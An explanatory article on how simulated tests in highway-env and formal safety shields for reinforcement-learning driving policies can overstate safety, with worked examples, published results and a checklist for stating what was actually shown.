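# How narrow simulated scenarios inflate safety claims for learning systems, and how to state what was shown

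## Background: how a learned driving policy is tested in simulation

Simulation testing means running driving software in a computer model of traffic and recording what goes wrong. Developers of automated vehicles rely on it because gathering enough data on real roads takes too long. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, put the distance required at millions or billions of miles. A simulator can run the same lane change a thousand times overnight without injuring anyone.

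These tests matter more when the software is learned. An engineer can read a hand-written braking rule, but a trained neural network's behaviour is spread across thousands of numbers, so a claim that the network drives safely tends to rest on its test record. How much the record supports that claim depends on what the simulator contains and which situations the tests covered, and it is easy to infer too much from a clean record in a narrow simulation.

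### Policies, episodes and scenarios

A *policy* is the learned rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. On a motorway, the input might be the positions and speeds of the nearest cars, and the output might be "move one lane to the left". *Reinforcement learning* produces a policy by trial and error. The program drives, receives a number called the reward after every action, and adjusts the policy to make actions that lead to more reward later more likely. Nobody labels individual lane changes as right or wrong. An *episode* is one simulated run, from a starting state to a time limit or a crash.

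A *scenario* is a situation that unfolds over time, such as a van drifting into the lane ahead, braking, and drifting back. Engineers describe scenarios at several levels of detail, using a scheme from *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018). The most general level uses ordinary language. In the paper's example, a car follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve. A *logical scenario* turns the words into parameters and gives each one a range, say a truck speed of 70 to 90 km/h and a gap of 20 to 80 metres. A *concrete scenario* picks one value for each, say 82 km/h and 35 metres. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes an overtaking manoeuvre in which one car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another and finishes 5 to 10 metres ahead. Even these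 two short ranges allow infinitely many different overtakings, and a test can run only some of them.

The term "concrete scenario" is ambiguous. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes scenarios that are concrete at the level of trajectories from those that are concrete at the level of attributes. The difference matters in a simulator where the other cars react, because their paths depend on what the tested car does as well as on the starting positions and speeds.

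*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) follows the standard ISO/PAS 21448 in defining a test case as a scenario with pass and fail criteria. Two possible criteria are "no collision" and "never less than one second behind the car ahead", and the same run can pass one and fail the other.

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. For an automated motorway driving system, it might be divided motorways with a dry surface, in daylight, at up to 110 km/h. The *operational distribution* is how often each scenario occurs in actual use within the ODD, which the ODD itself does not specify. A commuter on a ring road at eight in the morning and a salesman on an empty motorway at noon can both stay within the same ODD but meet very different traffic.

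Zhao and colleagues use this distribution to define their central quantity, the *failure probability per scenario*, which is the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from the operational distribution. It is the sum of the frequencies of all the concrete scenarios in which the system fails. In an invented example, ordinary car-following makes up 99.9% of a car's scenarios, and the policy fails in one in 100,000 of those. Trucks cutting in make up the other 0.1%, and the policy fails in one in 50 of those. The failure probability per scenario is then 0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.02, or about 3 in 100,000, and two-thirds of it comes from the truck scenarios.

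### The simulator: highway-env

highway-env is a free collection of small driving simulations, which Edouard Leurent published in 2018 and the Farama Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source tools for reinforcement learning, now hosts. Its purpose is research on tactical decisions, such as when to change lanes or slow down. It is light enough for a laptop. The worked example in the Farama Foundation's *Getting Started* guide trains a policy for 20,000 decisions in about 25 minutes, using a network with roughly 74,000 adjustable numbers. That example trains in a reduced version, highway-fast-v0, with three lanes, 20 other cars and episodes of 30 seconds.

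The standard version is highway-v0. According to the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page, its default set-up has four lanes, 50 other vehicles and a duration of 40 seconds. The policy makes one decision per second, and the simulator moves all the vehicles 15 times per second, so a full episode contains 40 decisions and 600 steps of motion. In the foundation's published source code, the road is straight and has a speed limit of 30 m/s (108 km/h). The tested car starts at 25 m/s, and the program places the other cars at random. The episode ends when the tested car crashes or the 40 seconds run out.

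At each decision the policy picks one of five actions: lane left, lane right, faster, slower, or no change. According to the Farama Foundation's *Actions* page, built-in controllers convert the chosen action into steering and acceleration, so the policy controls neither directly. An action that is impossible at that moment, such as moving left from the leftmost lane, counts as no change.

The policy receives a table of five rows, one for the tested car and up to four for vehicles near it. Each row records whether a vehicle is present, its position along and across the road, and its speed in both directions. The Farama Foundation's code has an option to include vehicles behind the tested car, but it is off by default. If the same four cars are listed in a different order, a simple network treats the scene as a new one. The Farama Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives this as a possible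 reason why policies trained this way are "reasonable but sub-optimal".

The default reward is a sum of terms for several aims, including speed and collision avoidance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the policy earns 0.67 for a second at 20 m/s in the leftmost lane and 1 for a second at 30 m/s in the rightmost lane. A crash reduces that second's reward by 0.67 and ends the episode, so the policy also loses whatever it would have earned in the remaining time.

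Nine further environments cover merging from an on-ramp, driving through a roundabout, parking, crossing an intersection without traffic lights, driving on a racetrack, keeping to a winding lane, overtaking against oncoming traffic, reaching an exit, and making a U-turn. Until July 2026, the surrounding cars in several of these environments could not detect a neighbour on the next stretch of road, and according to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* they crashed more often than they should have. An older note on the Farama Foundation's intersection page mentions such collisions and adds, "I figured it was fine for my own purpose". The fixed environments have new names, so version numbers matter when reading results, because traffic in merge-v0 behaves differently from traffic in merge-v1. The Farama Foundation's *Neighbour vehicles* list of affected environments does not include highway-v0,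 which is a single straight stretch of road.

highway-env leaves out much of real driving, which is reasonable for studying lane choice. The default observation comes directly from the simulator's record of where everything is, without noise or a camera that glare could affect. The simulator also offers lidar (a laser distance sensor) and greyscale images, but it computes the lidar distances from exact geometry, and the images are its own drawings of the scene. It has no pedestrians, weather or trucks, and all vehicles measure 5 by 2 metres. The default motion model, described on the Farama Foundation's *Kinematics* page, treats a car as a bicycle whose path follows from its speed and steering angle. The model ignores tyre grip, so the cars cannot skid.

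### The traffic around the tested car

The 50 other cars learn nothing. They follow two fixed rules from traffic research, one for speed and one for lane changes.

Speed comes from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. On an empty road an IDM car accelerates towards its target speed, more gently the closer it gets. Behind another car, the model works out a desired gap and compares it with the actual one:

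acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (d* / d)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, d the actual gap, d* the desired gap, a the maximum acceleration, and δ an exponent of about 4. Braking increases quickly as the gap closes because the gap term is squared. The desired gap is the sum of a standstill distance, the distance the car covers in a fixed time at its present speed, and an amount that grows with the closing speed. With the values on the Farama Foundation's *Behavior* page, a car at 25 m/s behind another at the same speed has a desired gap of 47.5 metres. If it is closing in at 5 m/s, the desired gap rises to about 64 metres.

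Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, list typical IDM values for different kinds of driver. The highway-env defaults make an odd mixture beside them:

| | Normal driver | Aggressive driver | Truck | highway-env |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time gap (s) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Standstill gap (m) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
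| Comfortable braking (m/s²) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

All 50 simulated drivers keep a normal driver's time gap, but accelerate and brake harder than an aggressive driver. The program varies only one part of their driving style, the exponent δ, between 3.5 and 4.5.

Lane changes follow a rule called MOBIL, short for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes". It uses the IDM to predict how hard each affected car would accelerate or brake after the change, then applies two conditions. The car that would end up behind must not have to brake too hard, and the change must bring a large enough gain in acceleration. That gain includes the neighbours' gains and losses, weighted by a "politeness factor". In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior*, the limit on imposed braking is 2 m/s², stricter than the roughly 4 m/s² that Kesting and colleagues suggest.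 The required gain is 0.2 m/s², and each car applies the rule once per second. The politeness factor is set to zero, so only the driver's own gain counts towards the second condition.

Both rules describe attentive drivers. Kesting and colleagues point out that traditional traffic models assume rational drivers "programmed to avoid collisions", and that the crashes that still happen in such simulations have no explanatory or predictive power. They write that simulating traffic safety would require modeling human perception and reaction "with all its weak points", and that no general way to do this existed at the time. The IDM drivers in highway-env react without delay and are never distracted.

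### Three results that go by the name "verified"

In vehicle engineering, verification usually means testing against requirements. Menzel and colleagues describe the process under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, as planning test cases, specifying the expected behaviour and its acceptable variations, running the tests and documenting the outcome. A system "verified" in this sense has shown no failures in the tests that engineers chose to run.

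In the statistical sense, a system is verified when its failure probability per scenario is below a stated limit, with a stated level of confidence. Zhao and colleagues argue for such claims because passing a long list of scenarios, even one that meets every coverage target, does not show how much risk remains. Establishing such a limit from test runs requires knowing how the tested scenarios relate to the operational distribution.

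In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs, "verified" means that someone has proved a property of a mathematical model. The proof covers every state the model allows, including states that no test ever visited. Treiber and colleagues apply similar reasoning to traffic rules when they argue from the IDM's equations that its braking makes the model collision-free. Kesting and colleagues add that MOBIL's limit on imposed braking excludes crashes from lane changes, as long as the speed model is itself crash-free. However, the IDM avoids collisions by braking as hard as the situation demands, while the highway-env code caps braking at 6 m/s² and advances time in steps of a fifteenth of a second. We therefore need a separate argument to show that a result proved for the equations holds for the program, and another to show that it holds on a road.

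### A running case: 1,000 episodes without a collision

A hypothetical developer has trained a lane-change policy by reinforcement learning and wants to know whether it is safe. The developer runs the trained policy in highway-v0 for 1,000 episodes, with every setting at its default and a new random arrangement of traffic in each episode. In the terms above, these are 1,000 concrete scenarios from one logical scenario, and the only pass criterion is "no collision". Every episode lasts its full 40 seconds. The test covers 40,000 decisions and a little over eleven hours of simulated driving, or about 1,000 kilometres if the car keeps roughly to its starting speed.

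The tested car hits nothing. The developer's summary reads: "Lane-change policy verified safe for highway driving: 1,000 episodes, zero collisions."

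## Taking apart a report of zero collisions

The developer's summary contains two numbers, 1,000 episodes and zero collisions. Neither shows how hard it was to avoid a collision. That depends on the experimental set-up, so anyone judging such a result should read the set-up before the abstract and write down:

- where the test episodes came from
- how the surrounding cars behave
- what the policy observes
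- what counts as a failure, and how long an episode lasts
- how many times the developers trained the policy, and what they compared it with

The next step is to ask, for each item, whether there would still be zero collisions if that item changed in a realistic way. If nobody has tested the change, the result holds only for the set-up as tested. Recent papers on *safe reinforcement learning*, which adds limits on dangerous behaviour to the usual pursuit of reward, are useful for practising this because several include a second test in which one of these items changes.

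### Test episodes from the training generator

highway-env creates each episode with a generator, a piece of code that places cars at random within fixed limits. A developer who trains and tests on the same generator still gets arrangements that the policy has never met. A clean result then shows that the policy has not just memorised particular arrangements, but it gives no information about traffic outside the limits.

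In a paper, the usual sign is that the authors give a number of test episodes but describe no separate test set. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) is more open. Its test in MetaDrive, another driving simulator, uses 50 episodes per training run, with random seeds 10000 to 10049. A random seed is the number that starts a random generator, and the same seed normally produces the same sequence. These seeds select scenarios from the training pool, even though they look new, so the authors call the results "in-distribution".

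Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tested driving policies under shifting conditions in merge-v0, highway-env's on-ramp environment. The hidden settings included traffic density and the aggressiveness of other drivers. A policy trained by a standard method (DQN) without added protection crashed in 5.6% of episodes when the settings stayed the same from one episode to the next, and in 19.1% when there was an even chance of a change before each episode. The experiment does not isolate which setting caused the increase. The old fault in how merge-v0's cars detect their neighbours may also have caused some of the crashes.

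In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) trained policies on 5,000 scenarios from recorded driving and tested them on 1,000 others. They also trained policies on one collection of recordings and tested them on another, using the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan. A policy gets 2 penalty points when it hits something or leaves the road. After training on nuPlan, one method (OnCRPO) averaged 1.56 points per scenario on unseen nuPlan scenarios and 7.61 on Waymo scenarios.

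### Surrounding cars that brake for the tested car

Suppose the tested car pulls in 5 metres ahead of a car that is going 5 m/s faster. In highway-env the car behind reacts at once, and if it brakes at the code's limit of 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 2 metres before the speeds match. A human driver who needs a second to react would close the whole gap before braking. The simulator records a pass for the tested car, although the car behind prevented the collision by braking.

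The words to look for in a paper are "IDM", "MOBIL" and "reactive". *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used IDM and MOBIL traffic in a modified version of highway-env. It trained a policy to reach the rightmost lane, with a previously trained "teacher" policy taking over at dangerous moments during training. In tests of 100 episodes per random seed, over "multiple" seeds, the policy crashed in 1% of episodes in light and medium traffic and in 2% in dense traffic.

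A later test replaced the simulated drivers with recordings of real cars on US Highway 101, which follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. The policy's crash rate rose to 9%, and one comparison method's rose from 6–9% to 39%.

Neither set of figures is a crash rate for real roads. A real driver would usually brake for a car that pulls in ahead, and a replayed car never does. The recorded traffic may also differ from the simulated traffic in other ways, such as density. But the test shows how much the 1% depended on the traffic model, and the paper's main comparison depends on it too. The abstract reports a crash rate 75% below that of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard safe-learning method, but that is the average for IDM traffic. In recorded traffic the reduction is 40%, from 15% to 9%.

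### Exact and instant observations

A policy that takes its inputs straight from the simulator always has the correct positions and speeds of the cars around it. Readers can often find this in a single sentence of the input description. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *SARAD*, assume complete information about the positions and speeds of all vehicles. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, take the true positions from CARLA, a three-dimensional driving simulator, and use only a collision sensor.

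Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested how much this matters by adding random noise to simulated laser distance readings. With a standard method called CPO, the average cost rose from about 2 to over 10, even at fairly low noise levels. When they gave the CPO policy an additional input, a learned prediction of how soon it would next break a safety rule, the cost stayed below 3. With perfect readings, the two versions had similar costs, 2.00 without the prediction and 1.52 with it.

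Delay also matters. If a perception system takes 0.2 seconds to locate a car and the gap is closing at 10 m/s, the policy receives a distance that is 2 metres too large.

### What counts as a failure

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) found 95 evaluation metrics in about 100 papers that use CARLA. The most common were success rate, collision rate and reward. A success rate can hide a large change in other measures. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya moved the OnCRPO policy from nuPlan to Waymo scenarios, its cost rose almost fivefold, but its success rate fell only from 92% to 90%, because success meant reaching the destination.

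Collision rates have a similar weakness, since a car that misses another by 20 centimetres scores the same as one that misses by 20 metres. In one of Tomashevskiy's comparisons, a protective layer reduced collisions from 17.5% to 0.2% of episodes, while the minimum distance to other vehicles fell by 29%. A simpler, fixed safety rule kept cars further apart than they were with or without the layer, but 6.7% of episodes still ended in collisions. Tomashevskiy regards this as a trade-off between safety and mobility, and warns against judging safety by distance alone. That view is reasonable in a simulator with exact positions, but on a road a smaller margin leaves less room for sensing errors.

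Near misses are easy to measure. Huang and colleagues use a score that grows as the time gap to a nearby car falls below 1.2 seconds. The score was between 0.09 and 0.16 in IDM traffic and 0.73 in recorded traffic. A developer can also log how hard the car behind has to brake after each lane change.

Some papers give no collision rate, but a reader can sometimes work out a minimum. In the abstract, Wu and colleagues describe a collision predictor designed to "guarantee the safety of the vehicle". Their results are average episode lengths and rewards. An episode ends only with a crash or after 40 seconds, so an average below 40 seconds means that some episodes ended in a crash. Late in training, the version with the longest episodes averaged 24.9. If the unit is seconds, as the definition suggests, at least 38% of those episodes ended in a crash, since even crashes at the very start would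 have to be that frequent to bring the average down to 24.9. The finished policy may crash less often, since training includes exploratory actions, but the results do not give its crash rate separately.

### Episode length, baselines and training seeds

A time limit excludes whatever would have happened after the episode ended. A policy that is tailgating when a 40-second episode ends still passes. Among the CARLA papers that Delavari and colleagues reviewed, limits range from 8 seconds for crossing an intersection to 300 seconds for completing a route.

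*Towards Robust Decision-Making for Autonomous Highway Driving Based on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports "a zero-collision rate in highway autonomous driving" in its abstract. Each simulation ran for at most 100 time steps, and the simulator's time step was 0.05 seconds. If these are the same steps, each simulation lasted at most five seconds, and the car covered less than 140 metres at its average speed of 27.5 m/s.

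The same paper has a baseline that is easy to beat. It took the settings for DDPG, an older learning method, from an earlier study and did not tune them for its more complex scenario. DDPG failed every test run. The comparisons with CPO and with a driver based on IDM and MOBIL are more useful, and both did far better on safety than DDPG.

Sometimes the most informative baseline is already in the experiment. Huang and colleagues' teacher policy, trained in a simpler environment, crashed in 1% of episodes, as did the finished policy. Further training therefore did not lower the crash rate, though it raised the policy's speed from 18.8 to 21.8 m/s and reduced the number of short time gaps.

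Training has random seeds too. They determine the network's starting values and the chance events it learns from, so one method produces a different policy with each seed. Testing one policy for a thousand episodes measures only that policy, so measuring the method requires repeated training. Wu and colleagues plot a single "representative" training run per version, Tomashevskiy uses three seeds, and Keswani and Bhattacharyya use four. The vision–language study uses three to ten for MetaDrive, depending on the difficulty, and warns that identical reruns in another of its environments "can diverge substantially". Developers who train ten policies and keep the one with the fewest crashes also need fresh episodes to measure it, because its score on the old ones is partly luck.

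### 0.00% in ordinary traffic, 13.4% with forced lane changes

Yan and colleagues report both of these collision rates for their own method, MoE-RM-SRL, on a three-lane road in CARLA. The method combines up to 11 neural networks with a safe-distance rule that can reject the actions they choose. Episodes last at most 40 seconds (320 steps of 0.125 seconds). The tested car's speed is capped at 10 m/s (36 km/h), which is slow for a highway. In ordinary traffic, the policy had no collisions in ten runs of 100 episodes, the same total as in the running case.

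In the second test, a car in the adjacent lane could force its way across when the tested car came close. Aggressive drivers did this with a probability of one in nine and cautious drivers with a probability of one in 27. Normal drivers never did it, and no car could do it more than once per episode. The collision rate rose to 13.4%, even though the average speed fell from 7.34 to 6.69 m/s. Some episodes may have contained no forced lane change, in which case the collision rate was higher in those that did.

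Yan and colleagues acknowledge in their results that safety "degrades materially", but in their conclusion they credit the method with "collision-free behavior during both training and deployment". That description fits their ordinary-traffic tests but not the 13.4%, or the collision rates the same method had with forced lane changes, which were 7.1% on two lanes, 4.6% when merging and 7.3% when exiting.

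Their two-lane results are even more useful for judging a clean record. Here are the shares of episodes without a collision:

| Method | Ordinary traffic | Forced lane changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MoE-RM-SRL | 100% | 92.9% |
| Action checking with part of the authors' method added | 100% | 87.5% |
| Action checking alone | 100% | 38.0% |
| Plain DQN | 8.6% | 5.0% |

Three methods have no collisions in ordinary traffic, but one of them crashes in most episodes when other cars force their way in. The ordinary test reveals plain DQN's failures but cannot distinguish between the other three.

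The 13.4% is not a crash rate for real roads either, because the experimenters chose how often cars would swerve. If one in 1,000 real driving scenarios resembled the second test, and the policy never crashed in the rest, it would crash in about 1.3 of every 10,000 scenarios. The "one in 1,000" has to come from data about real traffic, because the experiment provides only the 13.4%.

### Size of the test and wording of the claim

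The strength of the wording in these papers does not follow the strength of the test:

| Study | Evaluation | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | Training results, one run plotted per version | "guarantee the safety of the vehicle" |
| Yan and colleagues | 1,000 episodes on three lanes, plus forced lane changes | "collision-free behavior" |
| Huang and colleagues | 100 episodes per seed, plus recorded traffic | "under the evaluated scenarios" |
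| *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* | 50 MetaDrive episodes per run, 3 to 10 training seeds | "in-distribution" |
| Keswani and Bhattacharyya | 1,000 separate scenarios, four training seeds, a second dataset, sensor noise | "context-dependent" |

Huang and colleagues' qualification takes four words, and it makes their claim accurate.

### What small simulators are good for

Highway-env is still a useful tool because it needs little computing power. Huang and colleagues ran all their experiments on an ordinary PC with 16 GB of memory, while Keswani and Bhattacharyya needed 12 to 20 hours on a data-centre graphics processor for each training run. They compared five methods, each in two versions, on two datasets with four seeds. If every combination had its own run, that makes 80 runs and roughly 1,000 to 1,600 hours. Few research groups could repeat that for every new idea.

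Small simulators also allow controlled comparisons. Two policies can face the same starting traffic, which nobody could repeat on a public road, so differences in the results come from the policies. Researchers can also remove one component and measure the effect. When Huang and colleagues replaced their adaptive teacher intervention with a fixed one, the crash rate in medium traffic rose from 1% to 6%.

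This defence supports claims such as "method A crashes less often than method B in this simulator" and "this component reduces crashes under these conditions". It also supports using the simulator to reject policies, since one that keeps crashing among attentive, predictable drivers needs more work before anyone tries it on a road. It does not support a crash rate for real driving. Even a ranking may not carry over to other conditions. Keswani and Bhattacharyya found that methods ranked differently on nuPlan than on the Waymo data.

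### The checklist applied to the 1,000 episodes

The developer's test has a weakness under almost every item, and most of the follow-up checks are cheap.

| Item | In the 1,000 episodes | Next check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test episodes | Same generator as in training | Change the number of lanes and the traffic density |
| Surrounding cars | React at once and brake for the tested car | Add a reaction delay, or forced lane changes |
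| Observations | Exact and immediate | Add noise and delay |
| Failure | Collisions only | Log time gaps and the braking forced on others |
| Length | 40 seconds | Run some episodes for ten minutes |
| Training seeds | One policy | Train several, if the claim is about the method |
| Baseline | None | Run a simple policy on the same episodes |

Two of these items make each other worse. The default observation leaves out most of the traffic behind the tested car, so the policy often cannot know whether a faster car is approaching in the lane it is about to enter. If the policy changes lanes anyway, the IDM driver behind brakes. Some of the 1,000 clean episodes may therefore have avoided a collision only because the IDM driver braked, and the log of forced braking would show how many.

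A suitable baseline is a policy that always chooses "slower" and never changes lanes. If it also completes the 1,000 episodes without a collision, avoiding collisions in highway-v0 takes little skill. The developer should count the lane changes too. The default reward favours the rightmost lane, so a policy could move there in the first few seconds and stay. The 1,000 episodes would then consist mostly of driving straight ahead, even though the summary describes a "lane-change policy".

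## Working out what a formal safety proof covers

Unlike the tests listed above, a formal proof covers every state that its model allows, so some developers try to prove that a learned driver is safe. They usually place a filter, called a *shield* or safety layer, between the policy and the car, which lets an action through only after checking it against a safety rule. The proof then shows that the car, driven by the policy and shield together, keeps the rule if the proof's assumptions hold. It rarely shows much about the neural network itself.

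### From a model of the car to a fallback manoeuvre

A shield needs a model of its own car that gives the car's next position and speed for each steering and acceleration command. It also needs a limit on what other road users may do. Wang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* assumes that no car accelerates or brakes at more than 11.5 m/s² and that other drivers obey traffic rules, with some allowance for speeding.

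The shield uses these limits to compute a *reachable set* for each nearby car, which contains every position the car could occupy at a given time. Under the acceleration limit alone, a car moving at 25 m/s will be 19 to 31 metres further along the road after one second, and 27 to 73 metres after two. Traffic rules remove some of these positions. Exact sets take too long to compute, so the shield uses slightly larger ones. These include every possible position but make the shield more cautious than necessary.

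The shield then compares the planned path with the reachable sets. If they never overlap, no behaviour within the limits can cause a collision on that path. Wang and Althoff check two seconds ahead and replan every 0.4 seconds. A path that is clear for two seconds could still leave the car too close to a stationary queue to stop. The plan must therefore end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, for example with enough room to brake to a standstill behind the car ahead.

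If the policy's proposal fails the check, the shield replaces it with the closest safe plan. If the shield finds no safe plan, the car keeps following the last plan that passed. This fallback allows the proof to extend beyond two seconds. The car always has either a new safe plan or the rest of an old one, so if it is safe at one step, it is also safe at the next.

A simpler design uses a single condition and a single response. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), the learned controller drives while the distance to the car ahead is sufficient. When the distance is too short, a simple braking controller takes over until there is a comfortable margin. The proof needs only one central fact, that braking from any state that meets the distance condition avoids a collision. As *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains, this turns a question about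 the future into a condition the car can check now. It adds that nobody can ensure future safety without assumptions about other vehicles.

### Deriving a safe following distance

The best-known condition of this kind comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to react, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that moment. Then it brakes too. It avoids a collision if its total stopping distance is shorter than the gap plus the stopping distance of the car in front. The smallest safe gap is therefore:

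gap = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at b_r or harder, and the front car at b_f or less. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while reacting, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

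In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) calculated the safe gap between two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), where the rear car accelerates at 0.3 g during a reaction time of 0.5 seconds (g is 9.8 m/s²). In one case, the rear car then brakes at 0.6 g or harder and the front car brakes at 1 g or less. At worst, the front car stops in 31.9 metres, while the rear car covers 12.9 metres reacting and 59.5 metres braking, or 72.4 metres in total. The safe gap is the difference, 40.5 metres.

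Now suppose the front car brakes at 11.5 m/s² instead of 9.8. This figure is realistic, since *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, bases it on common values for midsize cars such as the BMW 320i. The front car now stops after 27.2 metres. The rear car has 40.5 + 27.2 = 67.7 metres available but needs 72.4 to stop, so it hits the stationary car at about 27 km/h. The algebra is correct, but the proof assumed that the front car could not brake this hard, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that the proof fails in this case.

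The choice of limits matters more than the word "proved" suggests. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, sets the reaction time to zero and gives both cars equal brakes, and openly describes this as a simplification. With both cars at 25 m/s, the published formulas and limits give very different gaps:

| Source of the limits | Reaction time | Hardest braking in front | Weakest braking behind | Safe gap |
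| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang | 0 s | same as behind | same as in front | 0 m |
| Krasowski and colleagues | 0.32 s | 11.5 m/s² | 11.5 m/s² | 8 m |
| Koopman and colleagues, good grip | 0.5 s | 9.8 m/s² | 5.9 m/s² | 40.5 m |
| Koopman and colleagues, rear car on ice | 0.5 s | no limit | 0.5 m/s² | 727 m |

Koopman and colleagues also found collisions that the original formula misses. The formula compares where the two cars stop, but a rear car with better brakes can hit the front car while both are still moving, even if the formula places its stopping point further back. If the front car brakes at no more than 0.5 g and the rear car at 1 g or harder, the original formula gives a safe gap of zero, while the corrected one gives 2.6 metres. The proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues does include the condition that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. But this condition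 appears in the middle of the proof, not beside the formula, so an engineer who copies only the formula will miss it.

### Lane changes in recorded German traffic

Krasowski and colleagues tested a shield on almost the same task as the developer's. They cut the highD dataset, 5.1 hours of drone recordings of German motorways, into scenarios of about 12.5 seconds. In each scenario they replaced a real car with the learned policy, which started from that car's initial position and had to reach where it had ended up. The policy chose between changing lanes to the left, changing lanes to the right and staying in lane, and the shield removed any option that could lead into another car's reachable set. If no option was left, a cruise control with a proven safe distance took over.

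They trained policies with and without the shield, using two types of neural network, and tested them on the fifth of the data that they had kept back. They also swapped the conditions, adding the shield to policies trained without it and removing it from policies trained with it:

| Training | Test | Collisions caused | Goal reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without shield | Without shield | 0.8–1.3% | 95–97% |
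| With shield | With shield | 0% | 75–88% |
| Without shield | With shield | 0% | 87% |
| With shield | Without shield | 23–27% | lower than without shield throughout |

The last row shows why the wording of a safety claim matters. A policy trained behind a shield never encounters the dangerous situations that would teach it to keep its distance, and without the shield it crashes in about a quarter of scenarios. It is accurate to say that the policy did not cause a collision while the shield was active, but calling the policy itself safe would be false.

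The word "caused" also matters. As in Huang and colleagues' test with recorded traffic, the other cars cannot react, so some drive into the tested car from behind. Krasowski and colleagues exclude these scenarios from the evaluation. This is a fair way to test whether the shield does what its designers proved, but it means the 0% figure leaves out some collisions.

In their later study, Wang and Althoff ran their shield with random actions on scenarios from the same dataset. Another vehicle caused a collision in 11.5% of the runs, while the tested car caused none. They call this property "legal safety", which means safety as long as other road users obey traffic law. The 11.5% is not an estimate for real roads, but both figures would matter to a passenger.

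Krasowski and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees safety in all scenarios". In the next paragraph, they warn that physical limits set too low lead to unsafe behaviour. Both statements are correct if "all scenarios" means all scenarios within those limits.

### A shield with an inaccurate model

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built shields for highway-env, the developer's simulator. Their method starts from a simplified world model, which lists the possible states of the traffic and the probability of moving from one to another after each action. For every state and action, a program calculates the risk of eventually breaking the safety rule, assuming the car always takes the safest available action afterwards. If an action leads to a state with no risk nine times in ten, and otherwise to a state with a risk of 20%, its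 risk is 2%. The shield blocks every action whose risk is above a chosen threshold.

For the highway tasks, the rule was to keep 20 metres from other cars, and the threshold was zero. In the hardest task, with three lanes and variable speed, the shield was a table with 232,216 entries that allowed no risk within the model. Yet the policy had "a small number of crashes" during training with the shield, which the authors attributed to the model not being fully accurate. They had already added one correction because the car's speed after some actions depends on the previous action.

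Highway-env is a small program with public source code and simple traffic rules. If a careful team's model of it can miss something that matters for safety, a model of real traffic needs much stronger evidence.

One response is to learn the model from data and include the uncertainty in the guarantee. Statistical errors in single best estimates of the model's probabilities undermine a shield, so *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a range of plausible probabilities. The resulting shield enforces the rule with a stated probability, and this guarantee holds with a stated confidence. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the model during operation. In most of its test environments, the shield had about as many safety violations as one using the true model.

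Both methods learn about the environment that supplies the data, so if that environment is a simulator, the confidence level applies to the simulator. An event missing from the model is also harder to fix than a wrong probability. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that a shielded system may break its rule if the model's structure differs from the real environment's, for instance because the model has no transition for a car that suddenly reverses.

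### Certifying a policy against small observation errors

The shields above rely on good information about nearby cars. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) examines how large an error in the observations a policy can tolerate. It uses a customised version of highway-env in which one neural network estimates the positions of other cars from an image and a second chooses the action.

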